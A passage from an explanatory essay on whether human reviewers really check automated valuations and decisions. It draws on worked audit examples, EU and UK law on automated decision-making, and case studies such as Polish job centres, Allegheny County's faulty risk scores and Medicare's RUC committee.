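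The effort to control overrides prompted a joint letter from the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and other patient groups, who said the direction chosen for lung policy appeared to override the unanimous recommendations of OPTN's own lung committee. They argued that the problem of out-of-sequence allocation had largely resolved itself for lungs, and they asked how officials had used the committee's advice and the clinical evidence.

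## What separates review from a rubber stamp

A committee is a rubber stamp if it would make the same decision whether the valuation was right or wrong. A committee that overrides very few valuations can look suspicious, because it may not be checking them. A sharp rise in overrides can also draw scrutiny, and one led federal officials to watch the American organ transplant system more closely.

The override rate, the share of reviewed valuations that reviewers change, is not enough by itself to distinguish review from a rubber stamp. If 5 valuations in 1,000 are wrong, a perfect committee changes those 5 and approves the other 995. A committee that changed 50 would look more active, but at least 45 of its changes would be mistakes.

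### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Suppose a system produces 10,000 valuations, of which 500 are wrong. Anna reads every case. She catches 30% of the errors, which is 150, and wrongly changes 2% of the 9,500 correct valuations, which is 190. Ben changes 340 cases at random without reading any. Both have an override rate of 3.4%, but only about 17 of Ben's changes are to wrong valuations. The table assumes, in Ben's favor, that he enters the right number for all 17.

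| | No review | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuations changed | 0 | 340 | 340 |
| Errors fixed | 0 | 150 | 17 |
| Correct valuations broken | 0 | 190 | 323 |
| Errors left at the end | 500 | 540 | 806 |

Ben changes many valuations, but his review is a rubber stamp because he is as likely to change a right valuation as a wrong one. Anna's review is real, since she is 15 times as likely to change a wrong one. It still adds 40 errors overall, because she corrects 150 wrong valuations but introduces errors into 190 right ones. Right valuations outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so she would reduce the total only if she were more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong valuation as a right one. If she changed only 1% of the right valuations, she would introduce 95 errors instead of 190, and the total would be 445, compared with 500 without review.

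Anna's review would do more good if the software made more errors. If 2,000 of the 10,000 valuations were wrong, she would correct 600 and introduce errors into 160 others. If only 100 were wrong, she would correct 30 and introduce errors into 198. A committee that was useful in a system's early years could therefore become harmful as the software improved, even if its members did the job as well as before.

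Counting errors treats them as equally serious, which they rarely are. If each of Anna's 150 corrections removes 10 points of error and each of her 190 mistakes adds 2, she removes 1,500 points and adds 380. A committee therefore needs to know the size of its reviewers' good and bad changes as well as the number.

### Seeded errors

Seeded errors are known mistakes that an auditor plants among real cases. If the auditor planted 100, Anna would change about 30 of them and Ben three or four. Anna's count would usually vary by chance between 21 and 39, so the auditor could easily tell her from Ben. But 100 seeded errors would be too few to reveal a drop in her catch rate from 30% to 25%. The auditor would need about 320 to estimate the rate to within 5 percentage points.

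The auditor also has to include cases known to be correct, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by changing everything. A hundred correct cases would be too few to measure Anna's wrongful changes, because she would typically change between zero and four of them. It is easier to have someone else recheck a sample of the changes she made in real cases. About 44% of her changes would turn out to be right, and a reviewer who is right less than half the time adds more errors than she removes.

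Seeds can also be easier to spot than the software's own mistakes. Anyone might question a seeded claim that a clinic needs 30 units of steel, but reviewers who learned the job from the engineers' figures may never question the software's labour estimate for a hospital bed. Ghanem (2026) proposes a way to measure this in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on software security. The auditor divides the share of the software's own errors that a reviewer misses by the share of independently seeded errors that the reviewer misses. If Anna misses 70% of the software's errors but only 35% of the seeds, the ratio is 2.

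A ratio above 1 suggests that the reviewer and the software miss the same kinds of errors. It could also mean that the seeded errors were too easy to catch, so the auditor should make them resemble errors found in earlier audits. In both cases, the catch rate on seeded errors overstates how well the reviewer catches real ones.

The auditor must keep a list of the seeded errors and remove them before they affect anyone. Reviewers should know that errors have been seeded, but not where. The test works only where there is a right answer, so an auditor can seed a wrong figure for a clinic's steel but not for the weight given to a bed.

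### Other signs of real review

Planting known errors to test whether reviewers catch them takes effort, so organisations often rely on signs of review that are easier to record. Reviewers or their managers can fake any of these signs, as well as the results of the planted-error tests.

| Indicator | How people can game it | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate on seeded errors | use easy seeds, warn reviewers or change everything | have outsiders write the seeds, and include correct cases |
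| Time per case | leave the file open | see whether slower reviewers catch more |
| Own judgment recorded first | enter a guess, or look at the software's answer | look for first answers that match seeded errors |
| Written reasons | paste in a standard paragraph or ask an AI to write one | question reviewers about a few of their cases |
| Override rate | make small, pointless changes | recheck whether the changes were right |

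Ghanem argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing, whatever the official procedure is. The argument holds only over a large enough caseload. If 5% of valuations are wrong, a reviewer who catches 30% of the errors and never changes a correct valuation still has a 22% chance of changing nothing in 100 cases. Over 1,000 cases, the chance is practically zero.

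Review time is better evidence of bad review than of good review. Someone who spends 20 seconds on a file that takes ten minutes to read can't have read it all, but someone who spends ten minutes on it may still not be paying attention. A committee that met for three hours every week and reviewed 10,000 valuations a year would have an average of 56 seconds for each.

Managers can also make careful review impossible by rewarding speed. The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) gives the example of Australia's Robodebt scheme. Staff were formally responsible for checking the automated debt notices, but they had performance targets that prioritised the number issued over accuracy, and many processed notices without proper review. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues more generally that an organisation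 can keep human oversight in name while its reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to use it. It recommends requiring reviewers to justify decisions in their own words.

Having reviewers record a judgment before they see the software's answer is probably the most informative of the cheaper measures. Barot (2024), in *Believing or doubting*, an article for the French data protection authority, cites a study in which the quality of the advice doctors received affected their diagnoses, whether they thought it came from an AI or a person. She suggests that the problem may have been that the doctors saw the advice before forming their own view, rather than that they deferred to a machine.

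A first judgment is especially useful when the case contains an error planted on purpose. Suppose the software's file lists a clinic's steel as 5 units when the building plans clearly show 3. If the reviewer's first judgment is also 5, she has probably seen the software's figure. If she writes 3 and then approves 5, we can see from the record that she dropped the right answer in favor of the software's. But working out an answer from scratch takes longer, and Barot warns that people who have already committed to an answer may reject a good suggestion because they are reluctant to change their minds.

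### Article 22 and the courts

Whether someone reviews a decision or merely rubber-stamps it can determine which legal rules apply. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An agency can't avoid this rule by having someone click "approve" without reviewing the decision. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and laws that contain suitable safeguards.

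The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, said in 2019 that reviewers must weigh and interpret a recommendation, must not apply it routinely, and need the authority and competence to go against it. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the regulator also said that reviewers must be confident that nobody will penalise them for an override. Organisations should look out for reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed the cases, because those decisions may count as solely automated. It is sensible to look for both signs, since reviewers would also routinely agree with accurate software.

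These rules protect individuals, so they would cover only part of a planning system's work. They would apply to a patient's place in a transplant queue or a household's tax bill, but not to the shadow price of steel, even if that price led the software to reject a clinic and hundreds of patients had to travel further. For covered decisions, a committee could satisfy Article 22 by reading and deciding each case. If it audited only a sample, the other decisions would remain automated, and the agency would need an exception, most plausibly a law that authorizes them with safeguards.

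The EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 makes it harder for a committee to rely on the fact that it makes the final decision. SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's creditworthiness for banks. Barot recounts that a bank employee formally made each lending decision, but staff systematically followed the score. The court treated the score itself as an automated decision because the bank drew strongly on it.

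The court's test concerns how much people depend on a score, not whether the score is right. A bank that always followed a perfect score would still depend on it. A committee that approved 9,950 of 10,000 valuations, and rejected the only 50 that were wrong, might also depend on the automated results. To defend itself, the committee would need evidence that its members would have rejected more valuations if more had been wrong. A high catch rate on errors deliberately planted among the valuations is such evidence.

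Courts in Amsterdam have applied Article 22 to drivers' pay and jobs. In 2021 a district court found that the ride-hailing company Ola had let software, with no human involvement, deduct money from drivers' earnings for invalid trips. In 2023 the city's court of appeal considered Uber's deactivation of several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their role little more than symbolic. A committee in Uber's position would have to show what its members examined and how they could have changed the result.

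The Dutch data protection authority has since fined Uber almost EUR 825 million over the deactivations. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* says the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, the Dutch authority classed the deactivations as automated because no human intervened.

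Uber has appealed. It denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations and says that 126 drivers across Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021, according to Newsbeast's *Πρόστιμο 825 εκατ. ευρώ στην Uber για αυτοματοποιημένες διακοπές συνεργασίας με οδηγούς*. A finding that no human was involved gives little guidance on how much human involvement is enough, but the appeal could give more if the judges examine what Uber's reviewers did.

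### Meaningful involvement in the UK

The UK relaxed its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. Under *Part 5 Data protection and privacy* of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, the use of software to evaluate a person's characteristics or behaviour.

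Draft guidance in ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) sets out five criteria. A reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

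Reviewers should meet these criteria for every decision about a person before it takes effect. Neither spot checks nor human involvement in designing the system is enough. A committee that set the weights and audited 300 random cases would not meet the criteria for the remaining cases, even if its audit improved accuracy more than a hurried look at every file would.

The ICO found a similar problem in how employers use recruitment software. In a case study in its *Meaningful human involvement*, the software marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review everyone, but studies the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, although a person clicked the button. A planning committee could easily make the same mistake by spending its meetings on projects the software had approved and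 accepting its rejections with little scrutiny.

None of the five criteria requires review to make decisions better. Anna could meet them all while making 190 valuations worse and 150 better. Her review would not meet the definition in the European Union's report, which calls oversight meaningful only if it improves the quality of decisions, but that report does not claim to interpret the law.

An agency can also accept that its decisions are automated and provide the safeguards the law requires. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says these include telling people about the decision and letting them make representations, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils, also distinguishes between human review that keeps a decision from being solely automated and review that the law requires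 as a safeguard.

A committee can much more realistically provide a safeguard. If people contested 900 of the 10,000 valuations, the committee that met for three hours a week would have about ten minutes for each. It would still have to sample the uncontested valuations, as with the insurance denials that nobody appeals.

The details may change. A statutory code that courts will have to take into account is not expected to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the code was still forthcoming in November. Ministers can define meaningful involvement by regulation under the parallel rules for law enforcement, in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018).

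### The AI Act and platform work

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers both how developers build high-risk systems and how people supervise them. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits and health care. The people supervising a system must be able to understand its limits, notice errors, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. As Barot notes, they must also be aware of their own tendency to trust it too much.

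A committee that could override and halt the system, and whose staff understood it, could probably satisfy Article 14 without reading every valuation. But the article doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so a committee could meet its requirements and still miss most errors. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment that took effect in July moved them to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

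The EU's Platform Work Directive comes closer to the work of a valuation committee, because it covers the pay that apps calculate for drivers and couriers. Workers can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system makes or supports, and then for a review. The platform must give a reasoned written reply within two weeks. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. The platform's overseers need the competence, training and authority to override the system, and the directive protects them from punishment for doing so.

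Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law and were still working on it in August, according to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026). A committee that met once a month would regularly miss the two-week deadline, so staff would have to answer most requests. The committee would be better suited to another of the directive's duties. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate, with workers' representatives, how automated decisions affect the people who work for them. If the evaluation included seeded errors, it could also test whether staff reviewing pay decisions caught mistakes.

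## Whether reviewers catch the machine's errors: evidence from agencies and experiments

Laws such as the AI Act are based on the assumption that people with the training and authority to reject a system's output will do so when it is wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) doubts this. He examined 41 documents from around the world that call for people to oversee government algorithms, including laws, bills, official guidance, court rulings and software manuals. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. The documents rarely cite evidence that people can do this job, and those that do usually include reservations.

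Green argues that people can't reliably tell an algorithm's good answers from its bad ones. He also argues that the promise of a human check makes faulty systems easier to adopt, and that agencies can then blame frontline staff for the results.

### Too much agreement and too much disagreement

Some of Green's evidence concerns people who trust a machine too much. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges have often trusted too little in software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. In several places they overrode recommendations to release people and kept them in jail, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

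Both groups seem to have had trouble telling the machine's right answers from its wrong ones. The judges are a weaker example than the police, though, because a judge who detains someone despite a low score may simply care more about public safety, a value judgment like the council's wish for more buses. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, either.

Green thinks the job itself is the problem, because agencies adopt software that predicts better than their staff and then ask the same staff to check it. He draws on Lisanne Bainbridge, who called this an impossible task in her 1983 work on the "ironies of automation". Training reduces people's tendency to defer to the software but doesn't remove it. This is a good reason to expect little from reviewers who have only the information the software uses, but it applies less to reviewers who know something more,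 like the merchants who knew which cars would need a new part.

A score can also change what people pay attention to. In simulated court cases, judges, law students and members of the public gave risk more weight relative to other considerations after seeing a risk score. City councillors who see that a clinic's inputs cost 9 points and the clinic is worth 8 might likewise spend the meeting on those two numbers and forget to ask what both leave out.

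Green reviews this research without pooling the results, so his conclusion that the "vast majority" of it supports him is his own judgment. He gives half a sentence to a study in which staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. That study deserves more discussion, but it has to be weighed against two other cases.

### Polish job centres

In 2014 Poland introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could apply for, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. The software used 24 pieces of data, eight from registration and the rest from an interview at the job centre. Between 2% and 5% of people went into the group closest to finding work, and about two-thirds went into a middle group that received most of the resources. Around 30% went into a third group that local job centres offered little.

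The government intended the software to advise clerks, who could accept or refuse each result. According to early statistics, they changed just under 1 in 100. Most lacked the time to consider each decision in detail, and they also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change. They would have to defend the change personally, but could blame the computer if they accepted a wrong result.

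If the software put 10% of people in the wrong group, the clerks fixed fewer than one error in ten, even if every override was correct. The clerks seem to have had doubts they didn't act on. In a government evaluation, 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% said the system should change.

The recorded rate may also miss some of the clerks' disagreement with the software. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, used interviews, documents and statistics to study why clerks who were critical of the software seldom overrode it. They found that clerks could also work around it without openly correcting it. In the interview, for example, clerks had to match a person's answer about the main obstacle to finding work to one of 22 options, so a clerk who wanted a different result could choose a different option.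 The log would then record the clerk as agreeing with the software, and an auditor could not use that record to learn what the software had got wrong.

Poland had no good substitute for the clerks' review. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska point out in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that the system deprived unemployed people of a right of appeal. The law also gave unemployed people no right to know how the software had reached its result.

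### When the machine explains itself

A common proposal for helping reviewers is to have the software output reasons for its recommendations. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025) reports a field experiment on this with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects that address social problems. In the experiment, 72 experts and 156 community screeners evaluated 48 entries to a 2024 challenge on global health equity. One group worked alone, a second received recommendations from the AI model GPT-4 without reasons, and a third received recommendations with a written rationale.

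*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane and Boussioux, 2025), the later version of the paper, covers 3,002 decisions, about 13 per person. The explanations made people rely more on the AI rather than strengthening their own judgment. Lane and Boussioux connect this to the mental effort of screening many projects quickly. According to *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a report on the research in the trade publication iStart, recommendations without reasons improved decisions. Adding reasons did not improve decisions, but it made people more likely to follow the AI and less likely to challenge it when it was wrong.

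One likely reason is that a language model can write a fluent case for a bad recommendation as easily as for a good one. A hurried reader can find the case reasonable without checking what it leaves out. Green cites earlier experiments with similar results, including some in which people trusted a recommendation more because of an explanation unrelated to how the algorithm worked.

MIT Solve's *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows* is more favourable. It reports that AI help brought reviewers' evaluations closer to those of experts, especially for novices, and that MIT Solve's screening tool halved screening time without lowering quality. MIT Solve received more than 2,900 applications in 2025 and estimated that screening them by hand would take over 190 hours, or only about four minutes each. But it is describing its own tool, and agreement with experts is an imperfect measure of whether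 a project will succeed. MIT Solve also warns that persuasive rationales may lead reviewers to dismiss unconventional ideas with high potential, which are probably the projects on which expert opinion is least reliable.

GPT-4 is now several generations old. Newer models are right more often, which makes following them safer, but they also write more convincing explanations when they are wrong. The result still fits Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, where people relied too much on an AI that explained its verdict. A committee reviewing the clinic should therefore ask for the building plans before the software's explanation.

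### Allegheny County's faulty scores

Researchers can rarely test reviewers by giving them wrong scores in real cases, because the errors could hurt someone. A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created such a test. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines the county's child welfare hotline, whose workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate.

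In August 2016 the county began showing the workers a risk score from 1 to 20 for each case. Software estimated how likely each child was to end up in care and how likely someone was to report the child again, then displayed the highest score for any child in the case. If a child's score for going into care reached 18, the software labelled the investigation mandatory. A worker could still decline to investigate, but only with a supervisor's approval.

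The county later discovered that the software had been calculating some scores from wrong data. For example, some database queries returned zero when the true figure was higher. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. They analysed 11,802 reports, leaving out those the county was legally required to investigate and those about families already under investigation.

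| Reports | Share that workers chose to investigate |
|---|---|
| labelled mandatory | 66% |
| labelled mandatory because of a wrong score | 57% |
| displayed score of 11–15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| displayed score of 11–15, other reports | about 30% |

The workers were much better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, they were about twice as likely to investigate. They investigated about the same share of reports that should have carried the mandatory label whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

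The difference was smaller for the mistaken mandatory labels. Workers rejected 43% of them, compared with 34% of all mandatory labels, so more than half of the families with a mistaken label still faced an investigation. Some of those investigations may have been sensible, because the wrong scores were usually close to the correct ones and workers had other reasons to investigate.

Later investigations suggest that the workers' corrections were mostly good. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. There is no such evidence for reports that the workers turned down, because nobody visited those families.

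The workers paid some attention to the software. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but chose different ones. Among reports whose correct score would have made an investigation mandatory, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

This is the best evidence here that people can use a score without following its errors. However, De-Arteaga and colleagues counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the model should have calculated. A correctly calculated score could still be wrong about a child. Hotline workers could see a family's true history even when the software had recorded it as zero, like a reviewer who has the clinic's building plans when the software's file lists the wrong amount of steel. Their success is much weaker evidence that they could catch a bad prediction made from accurate data.

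Some of the differences also arose because the facts changed after the call, such as who was suspected of harming the child. In those cases, the original score may have been right given what people knew at the time.

The results also do not show that workers noticed anything wrong with the software. They may have listened to the call, read the records and decided as they would have without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have detected the fault if the software had displayed the data behind each score. Reviewers can evidently work around the same fault in many separate cases without anyone identifying it, so a committee needs audits even when its reviewers are good.

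### Why the hotline workers did better

| | Polish clerks | MIT Solve screeners | Allegheny hotline workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence besides the software's output | an interview with the person | the project's application | the call and the family's records |
| Time | too little for detailed consideration | rapid screening | enough to inspect the records |
| Difficulty of disagreeing | possible trouble with supervisors | little, since the decision was theirs | supervisor's approval for the highest scores |

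All three groups had evidence of their own, so access to evidence can't be the whole explanation. The hotline workers also had time to use theirs. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite other research in which time pressure and complicated tasks made people rely more on automated advice.

Needing a supervisor's approval seems to have deterred workers less than one might expect, since they still rejected a third of the mandatory labels. The Polish clerks formally had more freedom but used it far less. How often people overrule the machine probably depends on whether supervisors treat disagreement as a normal part of the job, which may not be clear from an organisation's written rules.

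Hotline workers had another advantage because they had made these decisions without a score before August 2016 and already knew how to read the records. De-Arteaga and colleagues don't know whether workers hired later would do as well. Members of a new committee might have seen only finished valuations, but they could gain similar experience by valuing a few cases from scratch each month.

These accounts are plausible but untested. The three groups did different jobs in different countries, and De-Arteaga and colleagues could not vary the workers' conditions to see which ones mattered. They also suggest that the absence of explanations may have helped, because a neat summary of the data might have discouraged workers from opening the records. The MIT Solve experiment offers some support for this.

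Reviewers may also be better at catching errors about some people than about others. In experiments on predictions of teachers' performance, participants showed no general tendency to follow an algorithm when other evidence contradicted it. But they tended to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, with no significant difference between predictions from an algorithm and those from a human expert.

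Allegheny County's workers showed no clear pattern of this kind. After the county introduced the score, they investigated more of the highest-risk reports about both Black and white children, with a slightly larger increase for white children. Their response to those reports did not vary with neighbourhood poverty. A committee could check its reviewers by planting the same error in files about different groups and comparing how often they catch it.

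Reviewers may also accept mistakes more readily in one direction than the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland courts, where people had miscalculated recommended sentences. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to follow those that were mistakenly too low for violent offences. The hotline workers were better at correcting scores that were too low. An auditor should therefore measure the catch rate separately for valuations that are too high and too low, because an average could hide the fact that a reviewer corrects only one kind.

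### Does the promise of a check protect bad systems?

Green's second claim is harder to test because it concerns what officials would have done if they could not have promised human review. His best evidence is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling on COMPAS, software that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime. The court knew of concerns about errors and bias, but it allowed judges to consider the score when sentencing as long as they used their own discretion and received a list of warnings about the software.

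The court upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out the contradiction. There is no reason to use the score if it may not change any sentence, and if it may, general warnings don't tell a judge which scores to ignore. Still, the promise of human discretion persuaded the court to permit software it had doubts about.

The promise of human review can also shift blame from the people who chose a system to the people who review its output. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a facial recognition match, the police chief blamed poor investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. The officers should have investigated properly, but the department's leaders had chosen to give them a tool that the chief himself had said was wrong 96% of the time. A review committee could be in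 the same position if it had to answer for valuations from a system it had no power to reject.

Allegheny County fits Green's argument less well. The county defended its software partly by pointing to workers' willingness to use their discretion, and the study of the faulty scores suggests that this claim had some basis. Green would reply that even good reviewers can't justify a system that is unjust in itself, and that their success makes the system harder to argue against. This is true, but it doesn't show that review fails.

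Poland's system was eventually scrapped, even though clerks could override its decisions. The state audit office found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory, and the Human Rights Commissioner took it to the Constitutional Court. AlgorithmWatch reports that the court ruled in 2018 that parliament should have specified in law what data the software could use, and that the government decided to abolish the system by December 2019. Institutions outside the job centres brought this about after thousands of individual reviews had not, but it took them about five years, and the court's objection did not concern whether people were in the right group.

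Green wants that kind of scrutiny to happen before an agency uses an algorithm. The agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that people can do the checking the plan depends on. Researchers would test the arrangement in a laboratory, first with members of the public and then with practitioners. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report before the system was used, and the agency would keep monitoring it afterwards. Since 2018, city departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, have similarly needed the city council's approval before using surveillance technology.

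A committee could realistically do this, because it would judge a system once rather than thousands of results. The requirement would also apply to the committee itself, so if the city's safety case depended on councillors catching bad valuations, someone would first have to test how many they caught. Green acknowledges that getting the public to take part effectively remains an open problem, and he has no evidence that councils would judge these reports well.

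### From one reviewer to a committee

Green limits his argument to a person judging a particular output and excludes councils and task forces. The clerks and hotline workers also decided individual cases, sometimes with a supervisor. Their results may not hold for a committee, because a group may catch errors that each member would miss alone, or may talk a member out of a correct objection.

Voting rules alone can make a large difference. Anna, the reviewer in the earlier example, catches 30% of errors and wrongly changes 2% of correct valuations. Suppose five people with her abilities review the same 10,000 valuations, of which 500 are wrong. The table compares two assumptions. In the first, each person has an independent 30% chance of catching each error. In the second, all five miss the same half of the errors, and each person has an independent 60% chance of catching each of the rest,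 so each still catches 30% of all errors on average.

| People who must object | Errors caught, independent reviewers | Errors caught, shared blind spot | Correct valuations challenged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna alone | 150 | 150 | 190 |
| any one of five | 416 | 247 | 913 |
| at least three of five | 82 | 171 | 1 |
| at least four of five | 15 | 84 | 0 |

If the reviewers are independent, a majority vote catches fewer errors than Anna does alone, but it almost never makes a correct valuation wrong, so it leaves 419 errors in total, compared with her 540. A four-vote rule like the liver board's would change almost nothing. If any one member can object, the committee finds far more errors but also raises 913 false alarms, so it would need a second stage to filter them out.

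A shared blind spot limits what any of these rules can achieve. If everyone has seen the same persuasive explanation, adding members won't help catch the errors it conceals. This is another reason for members to record their own judgments before seeing the software's answer.

The second stage would depend on whether a minority can persuade the others. If the five reviewers are independent, only one or two of them notice the error in 334 of the 416 cases where it is caught. The debate experiments by Carro and colleagues suggest that a correct minority would be bad at persuading the others in a group of similar members and better in a diverse group, though a committee discussing valuations might behave differently.

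Public accountability may help reviewers catch the machine's errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people who had to answer to others for their decisions deferred less to automated advice, and they think this matters for elected officials. An elected committee might also defer less, unless its members expect to share the blame for a mistake.

The committee can correct factual errors without relying on persuasion. If one member thinks a clinic needs 2 units of steel instead of 3, that member should be able to have someone check the building plans without first winning a vote.

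## Independence and the power to bind

A committee can catch an error and still fail to correct it. Its members may depend on someone who gains from the wrong number, or they may correct it in one case while the operator goes on using it in all the others. A committee's formal powers are a poor guide to whether either will happen. The doctors' committee that advises Medicare on fees can't bind anyone, yet the government adopts most of its numbers. Members of an Australian tribunal could bind the government in every case they heard, and they rejected the method behind the Robodebt debts hundreds of times, but the scheme went on for years.

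### The prize for influencing a goal

One of the main jobs of Parson's AI planner, Max, is to stop firms from profiting through market power. Parson finds it ironic that anyone who could influence Max's goal, even slightly, might gain more than any monopolist. He calls this capture, meaning control of a public body by the interests it should be judging, and considers it the biggest risk in choosing the goal. Max's apparent neutrality might also hide such capture.

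This kind of influence could be hard to notice in the city's plan. Suppose the city pays for labour and steel at their shadow prices. Raising the value of a bus from 4 points to 6 leaves the plan unchanged but changes who gets the money.

| | Bus valued at 4 | Bus valued at 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Beds and buses | 40 and 20 | 40 and 20 |
| Paid for labour | 200 | 133 |
| Paid for steel | 80 | 187 |

A steel company would more than double its income and workers would lose a third of theirs, while the plan provided the same beds and buses. The company could pay for a campaign about better bus services without mentioning steel. To guard against this, the council would have to find out who gains from each proposed weight, as well as what the new plan would produce.

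Parson also worries about capture by the government. He thinks it might be a small step from correcting prices for pollution to rewarding conformity, piety or obedience to the people in power. A committee therefore needs independence from the politicians who run the system as well as from the companies the system affects. Parson wants openness about how engineers build and train Max, and redress for people it harms, but admits he can offer little else except calls for vigilance.

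### Election, appointment and lot

Elected members need campaign money, and the people with the most at stake in a committee's decisions have the most reason to give it. Suppose an appeal board can cut an office block's tax by $1 million, and 10,000 homeowners each pay $100 more to make up the difference. The owner could spend $50,000 on a board member's campaign and still be $950,000 better off, whereas no homeowner would sensibly spend more than $100 to stop the cut. A lawyer who earns a share of every reduction has the same interest in dozens of cases at once.

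Tax lawyers might donate to candidates who already think assessments are too high, so their donations would not prove that they had bought influence. An auditor could test for influence by comparing the reductions won by donors' clients with those won by other owners of similar buildings. The Cook County Treasurer's finding that hiring a lawyer had no clear link with winning is weak evidence against favouritism, because successful appeals can bring reductions of different sizes, and an average across all lawyers could hide favours to a few donors. A county could make board members withdraw from donors' cases, but if one of three commissioners withdraws, the other two can deadlock.

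Appointed members don't need donors, but they may need the person who appointed them to reappoint them. Crikey, an Australian news site, alleges that the government "moved on" the tribunal members who had ruled against Robodebt. A member's term can end for many reasons, so the timing alone would not prove retaliation. But members who suspect retaliation may become cautious even if they are wrong. A single long term would reduce the pressure, and so would having members appointed by someone other than the minister whose system the committee reviews.

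Committee members drawn by lot don't owe their places to anyone, and drawing new members for each case makes the committee harder to control. A company needs to win over only three members of a permanent committee of five to control every decision. If the city instead draws five new members for each case from 300 eligible people, a company that has won over 60 of them will have a majority about 6% of the time, and at least four of the five votes less than 1% of the time.

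Choosing members at random doesn't remove an interest that everyone in the pool shares. Five surgeons drawn at random to value operations would still share the interests of surgeons. Ordinary citizens avoid that problem, but they know less about the subject, so whoever drafts their options and explains the model has more influence over them. They may also leave before the results arrive and so have no chance to learn from their mistakes.

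These differences suggest electing the people who set the weights, because voters should be able to remove them. Choosing members at random suits disputes over single valuations, where a company knows exactly which decision it wants to influence.

### The doctors who value doctors' work

Medicare sets a doctor's fee largely by multiplying a service's relative value by a dollar amount that is the same for all services. Part of the relative value represents the doctor's own work. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, has long relied on the Relative Value Scale Update Committee, or RUC, for these numbers. The American Medical Association (AMA) and the specialist societies run the committee, and most of its members are doctors whom those societies nominate. The RUC bases its work values on surveys of doctors, according to Health Capital Consultants'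 *2026 MPFS Final Rule Increases Physician Payments*.

CMS accepted 90% of the committee's recommendations for 2026, according to UHMS, a society for hyperbaric medicine. Like an override rate, this figure doesn't show whether CMS checked the committee's numbers or accepted them because it had none of its own.

Critics say that specialists dominate the committee and overvalue procedures compared with ordinary visits to a family doctor. The committee's defenders reply that practising doctors know best what the work involves, and that the government makes the final decision. The point about doctors' expertise is reasonable, but it doesn't remove their conflict of interest. The government's final decision is a safeguard only to the extent that the government can check the committee's valuations.

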